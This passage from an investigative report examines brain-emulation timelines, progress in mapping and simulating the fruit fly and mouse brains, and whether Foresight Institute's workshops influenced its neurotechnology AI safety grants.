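A comment under the write-up by Thiergart and Norman allows a rough calculation. It cites an estimate by Stevenson and Kording, based on about 60 years of data, that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 7.4 years. If the trend continues, the time needed is:

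years = 7.4 × log₂(neurons wanted ÷ neurons recorded now)

The commenter starts from 10,000 neurons, a figure they call optimistic, and puts a mouse brain at about 100 million. That is a 10,000-fold increase, or 13.3 doublings, which would take about 98 years from 2023, until around 2121. Reaching the roughly 100 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 172 years, until around 2195.

The comment's dates, 2030 for the mouse and 2104 for the human, don't follow from its own figures. The 74 years between them are about right for a thousandfold increase, but the seven years from 2023 to 2030 allow only about one doubling, to 20,000 neurons. The neuron count would have to double every nine months to reach a whole mouse brain within ten years.

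This doesn't rule out lo-fi emulation, which is supposed to work without recording every neuron. A new technology could also break the trend, and whole-brain recording would probably require one, because electrodes damage the brain. The comment measures this damage with the butcher number, the number of neurons destroyed for each one recorded. It is about 200 for the Utah array, an implant used in people, and about 2.5 for the newer Neuropixels probe. A whole-brain recording would need a butcher number of zero. Norman was interested in ultrasound because it can image the brain less invasively, though it doesn't yet pick out single neurons.

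### The fly and the mouse in 2026

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into recording neural activity, mapping structure and simulating the result. Mapping has recently advanced a long way in the fruit fly. In September 2026 an international team published the complete wiring diagram of a male fly's central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). It is the first fly map to include both the brain and the nerve cord, joined through an intact neck, so researchers can follow signals from the eyes to the legs.

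Simulation has advanced too, using surprisingly simple methods. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how the 2024 fly model by Shiu and colleagues works. It treats each neuron as a leaky bucket that fills with input and fires when it reaches a threshold. In simplified form, the voltage V of neuron i changes as follows:

τ dVᵢ/dt = (V_rest − Vᵢ) + w Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t)

Here Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if they are inhibitory, and sⱼ(t) represents neuron j's recent firing. The constant τ sets how fast the voltage leaks back to its resting level, V_rest. If a neuron has 20 excitatory synapses from one neuron and five inhibitory synapses from another firing equally often, its input is proportional to 15w. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties and found a single value of w for the whole brain by trial and error.

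Andregg and Aurelia Song, another workshop speaker, founded Shiu's company, Eon. Sandberg and Hanson are advisers. The embodied version of the fly model walks, grooms and feeds without hand-coded behaviour or machine learning, according to Eon's *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*. But it can't form memories, because its connections never change, as Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out. Eon uses the widely repeated figure of 91% accuracy for the match between the model's neural responses and a real fly's in the 2024 paper, not for how realistically the virtual fly behaves.

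The new map inspired hobbyists to build virtual flies that played video games. "We have not uploaded flies," Mineault wrote in response. Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find didn't run a full loop from sensing to movement. The creator of the fly that played Beat Saber had trained it on one song, and it made little use of what it saw. The map also leaves out the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron.

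Other neuroscientists are divided. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, who works in the laboratory of 2025 workshop speaker Ed Boyden, notes that scientists have the complete wiring diagram of *C. elegans* but have not yet emulated its brain activity. Deng wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. Ila Fiete finds the early results promising but doubts that they will easily extend to a whole brain, because nobody knows what most of its circuits do. Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine uploading a mind with current knowledge, but doesn't rule it out.

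Mapping the mouse brain is much further behind. Eon has scanned 1.81 cubic millimetres of mouse brain finely enough to see synapses, and is scanning about one more cubic millimetre each month. A mouse brain is roughly 500 cubic millimetres, so scanning all of it would take about 40 years at that rate, although Eon says it is speeding up. Tracing the neurons is another bottleneck. The male fly map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, or about one year for every 3,800 neurons. A mouse brain would take around 26,000 years of labour at that rate, so mapping a whole one depends on much better automation.

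### Could emulation arrive in time?

The McGovern Institute says researchers expect a complete map of the mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years. The general comparison from the 2024 workshop implies a hi-fi human emulation by 2034 and a lo-fi one by 2031. The hi-fi date now looks very unlikely, because researchers don't expect to finish even the mouse map by then. The lo-fi date doesn't depend on a full map, but nobody has yet shown that the lo-fi method works for a whole mammal.

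Thiergart told the 2023 workshop that they had cut their estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five because of technical progress, which would mean 2028. By late 2026, AI agents could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they were doing a growing share of AI research. This makes the short timelines discussed at the workshops more plausible than the long ones, though it doesn't settle when AGI will arrive.

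AI could also speed up neuroscience. Rao notes that participants in 2024 repeatedly said better research tools might shorten their timelines considerably. AI already does much of the neuron tracing. But this only helps the safety argument if AI can solve the remaining problems of brain emulation before it becomes dangerous. An AI that could do so by itself might already be the kind of system that emulation was supposed to protect people from.

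Thiergart and Norman considered slowing AI down to give neurotechnology more time. They thought this would be difficult, because it would require cooperation across the AI community and go against people's financial and personal incentives.

### Could the research make AI more dangerous?

Researchers will understand parts of the brain long before they can emulate all of it. AI developers could use some of that knowledge to build more capable systems, and those systems wouldn't have human values just because one component came from a brain. An emulation project that stalled halfway might therefore do more harm than good. The Foresight Institute report on the 2023 workshop raises this concern, and Thiergart and Norman suggest that a technology perhaps shouldn't count as an alignment approach if it increases AI's capabilities more than its safety.

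One response is to keep sensitive results confidential, as Thiergart urged in 2023. But investors may want access, and other groups may make the same discoveries. Secrecy would also conflict with the field's practice of sharing data. The lo-fi group called for open data in 2024, and the male fly map is available to anyone.

Researchers could instead concentrate on work that is less useful to AI developers. A map of which neurons connect is probably fairly safe, because it doesn't explain how the brain learns. By contrast, Chklovskii proposed in 2023 that neurons act as feedback controllers and can learn from local information, without the error signals that developers use to train today's AI. If that theory is right, it might interest AI companies as much as neuroscientists. An emulation project would still have to work out how brains learn eventually, because an emulated person who couldn't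 form memories would be little help with AI safety.

Neuroscience may also make little difference to the pace of AI, which has advanced rapidly without a detailed understanding of the brain. In that case, partial results pose little danger. But the faster AI advances without neuroscience, the less time there is to finish an emulation.

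## Did the events shape Foresight's AI safety grants?

The workshops probably influenced which neurotechnology projects Foresight funded, but there is no direct proof. Foresight opened its AI safety grants in August 2023, three months after the Oxford workshop, and several people who attended the workshops later held grants. But the same leaders ran both the workshops and the grants, so the overlap may just reflect what they already wanted to support.

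### How the programme works

Foresight began with three areas it considered under-explored: neurotechnology, computer security for AI, and ways for many AI systems to interact safely. In its announcement on LessWrong, Foresight said it expected to give between $1 million and $1.2 million a year across all three. The first ten grants totaled $440,000. In an appeal on the charitable funding site Manifund, Foresight wrote that it had found 12 more applications worth supporting but had run out of money. It had also often given successful applicants only the lower end of what they asked for.

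Foresight's AI safety grant budget then grew. It reported giving $1.5 million in AI safety grants in 2024, close to the $1,468,345 in total grants on its tax return for that year, according to Civic Intelligence, which compiles tax return data. In 2025, Foresight advertised $4.5–5.5 million a year in its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*, with grants typically ranging from $10,000 to over $300,000.

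The Foresight Institute's $5 million a year was the budget for the whole grant programme, although one event page, *Foresight's 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025), gives the impression that neurotechnology alone received it. In a newsletter from the same year, the Foresight Institute (2025) described the $5 million as covering 39 topics in four categories, including neurotechnology. A listing of the call, *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant*, also gives $4.5–5.5 million as the total for all four. An equal split would have left about $1.25 million for neurotechnology, but the actual shares are not public.

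It is also unclear whether Foresight spent the full amount. It warned neurotechnology applicants that it was changing the programme's focus and would fund only a few exceptional projects in the third quarter. The advertised budget for 2026 was lower, about $3 million, according to fundsforNGOs, which lists funding opportunities.

By then Foresight had tied its grants to "AI Nodes", shared offices with their own computing power in San Francisco and Berlin. It told applicants in *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin* that it would favour projects that use AI as their main tool and people who want to take part in a node. The latest call closed on 31 October 2026, and typical grants are $30,000–100,000, according to Foresight's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*.

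Foresight Institute staff check each application for fit and quality, then send the strong ones to technical advisers. The criteria in *AI-first science*, the part of the latest call that covers brain research, include how much a project could reduce existential risk from AI, whether it can produce concrete results within one to three years, and whether the team can carry it out. Grantees must make their code, data and results open source. Attending a workshop is not a criterion, but Foresight doesn't name the advisers in its calls, so it is unclear whether workshop speakers help choose the grantees.

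### How the neurotechnology area changed

Foresight has rewritten its description of the neurotechnology area several times:

| Call | What Foresight wanted to fund | How it might help with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Emulation, lo-fi emulation, BCIs, and studies of whether the area was worth pursuing | Software based on human brains might share human values |
| 2024 | BCIs that improve cognition or link people with AGI, emulation, and lo-fi emulation | Emulations should be easier to align than AGI that is less like a brain |
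| Mid-2025 | Lo-fi emulation, AI models tuned on brain data, secure BCIs, and brain-inspired AI | AI would become more human-like, and people would keep meaningful control |
| Late 2025 | AI models that help to map, simulate and understand brains | Humanity would be in a better "defensive position" |
| Autumn 2026 | Hi-fi and lo-fi emulation, cheaper brain mapping, and better brain preservation | Emulation could be an alternative to misaligned AI, and could also help medicine and longevity |

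The 2023 grant call is the one worded most like a workshop description. In its description of the Oxford workshop, the Foresight Institute had suggested a "re-ordering of technology arrival" that might reduce the danger from AGI "by the presence of aligned software intelligence". It used both phrases again in *Exciting announcement launching our grant for underexplored approaches to AI safety*. The shared phrases show that the two programmes had the same premise. But because Foresight wrote the workshop description before anyone gave a talk, they don't show that the discussions in Oxford changed anyone's mind.

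A more telling similarity is the idea of filming an animal for its whole life. One of the Oxford working groups had proposed this for a mouse, as the basis for a lo-fi emulation. Foresight gave "extensive lifetime video of an organism" as its example of a lo-fi project when it described the grants on Manifund. Foresight may well have taken the idea from the working group. If so, it didn't follow the participants' vote, because the mouse project came sixth out of eight in the Foresight Institute's ranking.

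The link is weaker for later calls. In mid-2025 Foresight favored "pragmatic, functional approaches" such as lo-fi emulation over expensive long-term research. This fits the Berkeley workshop's lower cost estimates for lo-fi emulation. But Foresight had already called the lo-fi approach cost-effective in 2023, so the estimates may only have confirmed its existing view. It invited hi-fi proposals again in 2026.

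The grants seem to have influenced one workshop. In late 2025, Foresight asked for projects that use AI models to "map, simulate, and understand biological intelligence", according to its *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area*. The September 2026 workshop had much the same emphasis.

### The three grantees at Berkeley

Mitelut, Collins and Bauer presented their work at the Berkeley workshop as existing grantees. The sizes of their grants are not public.

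Foresight funded Mitelut to develop a "Turing test" for cloned organisms. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Mitelut's clones are computer models of rodents, so the test is whether anyone can distinguish a model's behaviour from a real animal's. According to Rao, the project also covered how to model what an animal finds rewarding, and adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. These attacks matter for safety because a model that passes in ordinary conditions might still behave quite differently from the animal in unusual ones. Mitelut has since moved to Netholabs, and there is no sign of a published result from the test.

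Collins received a grant for the X-ray method they had presented in Oxford, and planned to develop it with the company Panluminate and with synchrotron facilities. The connection to AI safety is indirect. According to the project description published by the Foresight Institute, faster imaging would help researchers understand processes such as empathy and motivation, which would help developers design AI closer to human interests. Each step could take years. The clearest related result is the 2025 comparison of imaging methods by Collins and colleagues. However, they had already written a preprint by the time of the Berkeley workshop, and in the paper, X-ray imaging of a whole brain is still only a prospect.

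Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey is trying to simulate a brain growing from a single precursor cell instead of copying a finished one. This could be easier than specifying billions of neurons and trillions of synapses one by one, since a real brain also develops from relatively compact genetic instructions. In Oxford, Bauer had suggested growing a standard brain and then adjusting it to match a particular person, using data such as recordings from an electrode cap. Such coarse recordings seem unlikely to contain enough information to reproduce someone's memories or values, as the safety argument requires.

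In November 2024, Foresight reported that Bauer and colleagues had published a related result, a statistical method for calibrating models of how neurons grow, in the *Journal of Mathematical Biology*. Foresight described Bauer as one of its Fellows and didn't mention the grant, so the grant may not have funded the paper.

### Did attending a workshop help people get funded?

Collins and Bauer are the best evidence that the events shaped the grants. Each presented an idea in Oxford in May 2023 and held a grant for it a year later. Foresight's leaders had heard the talks, and may have encouraged the two to apply or been more confident in their proposals. But Collins and Bauer might have applied anyway, since Foresight advertised the grants publicly and their research fitted the call.

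The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* follows a similar pattern. Foresight funded it to bring emulation to wider attention and attract talent and money. Three of its five authors had been in working groups at Berkeley. Niccolò Zanichelli and Isaak Freeman were two of the three members of the hi-fi group, and Shiu was in the lo-fi group. The workshop may have helped bring them together. However, none of the five was in the separate Berkeley group updating Sandberg's 2008 roadmap, so the report was not simply a continuation of that project.

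Researchers clearly did not have to attend a workshop to get a grant. Mitelut was not on the participant list for Oxford but had a grant by the time of the Berkeley workshop. Foresight names five grantees on its 2025 neurotechnology page, and four of them took part in at least one workshop. The fifth, Uwe Kortshagen of the University of Minnesota, is on none of the three participant lists.

The four-out-of-five figure is weak evidence that the events shaped the grants. Few researchers work on neurotechnology for AI safety, so the same names would probably come up even if Foresight chose its guests and grantees independently. Foresight also invites grantees to its workshops, so some people may attend because they have a grant. Ed Boyden, Andrew Payne and Talmo Pereira all presented at the 2025 workshop and are on Foresight's list of people it has previously funded, but the list doesn't show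 whether the funding or the invitation came first.

The closing pitches at the 2025 workshop offered the most direct route to a grant, but it is unclear whether any of them led to one. Richard Csaky is the attendee most likely to have won a grant this way. Csaky, an independent researcher, attended in October 2025 and is now a grantee of the AI Nodes, which Foresight announced the following month. Csaky has also given a seminar for Foresight on predicting brain activity the way language models predict text. But Foresight hasn't reported whether Csaky pitched anything.

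Foresight does sometimes fund projects because of an event. At a 2025 workshop on AI and longevity, Collins, Kris Ganjam and Ben Moskowitz won $10,000 for an AI model that would predict a cell's gene activity from its shape. This was a workshop award, like the small development grants in Oxford, and not one of the AI safety grants.

A better test would compare workshop attendees with non-attendees who submitted proposals of similar quality. If the attendees won grants more often, the workshops probably helped. This test would require Foresight to release data on unsuccessful applicants. It is also too early to judge from the September 2026 workshop, because Foresight expects to take about three months to review the applications it received by the end of October.

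### The $20 million plan and the mouse prize

The $20 million endowment that Peren promoted in Thailand in 2024 would have funded fast grants each year and a grand prize for achieving emulation. It was meant to support many approaches at once, since nobody knew which would work. Peren was looking for donors and advisers.

Foresight could not have paid for this itself. It had total assets of $8.9 million at the end of 2024, according to its *Audited Financial Statements 2024* (2026), and donors had restricted the use of $4.2 million of that. There is no sign that it raised the $20 million. By mid-2025 it was giving fast grants of around $10,000, but these were for longevity and nanotechnology.

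The second plan was a $1 million prize for a lo-fi emulation of a mouse brain. Rao's report on the Berkeley workshop includes an announcement that Foresight "will be launching" the prize, with the rules and application process to follow in the coming months. On the event page for the 2025 workshop, Foresight wrote that it "administers" a $1 million prize for lo-fi emulation, but the prize probably never opened. There is no sign of any rules, deadline or winner. Foresight left it out of the prize deadlines in its mid-2025 newsletter, and by October 2026 it was not among the activities listed in Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology*.

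The prize may have started with the Oxford working group, which had the same goal of a lo-fi mouse. One participant had signed up as a possible funder of that project, according to Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 4 Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads WBE Workshop 2023* (2023). Whether that person offered money for the prize is unknown.

### Who made the decisions?

Duettmann initiated the grant programme and chaired the workshops in Oxford and Berkeley, and so could have carried ideas from the workshops into the grants, but could equally have brought the same ideas to both. Foresight named Beatrice Erkers and Niamh Peren as co-directors of the grants in the Manifund appeal. Peren still had that role in November 2024, according to the speaker biography for Peren's *Neurons to Networks* (2024).

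There is no evidence that de Kerhuelvez took part in decisions about the AI safety grants. The only grants their Foresight Institute profile mentions are Shift Grants, a separate programme they started with Edge City. That programme is their closest documented connection to neurotechnology funding. Its interest form lists neurotechnology as one of six areas, along with biosecurity and cyber defence, and the programme had at least $200,000 in initial funding for all six.
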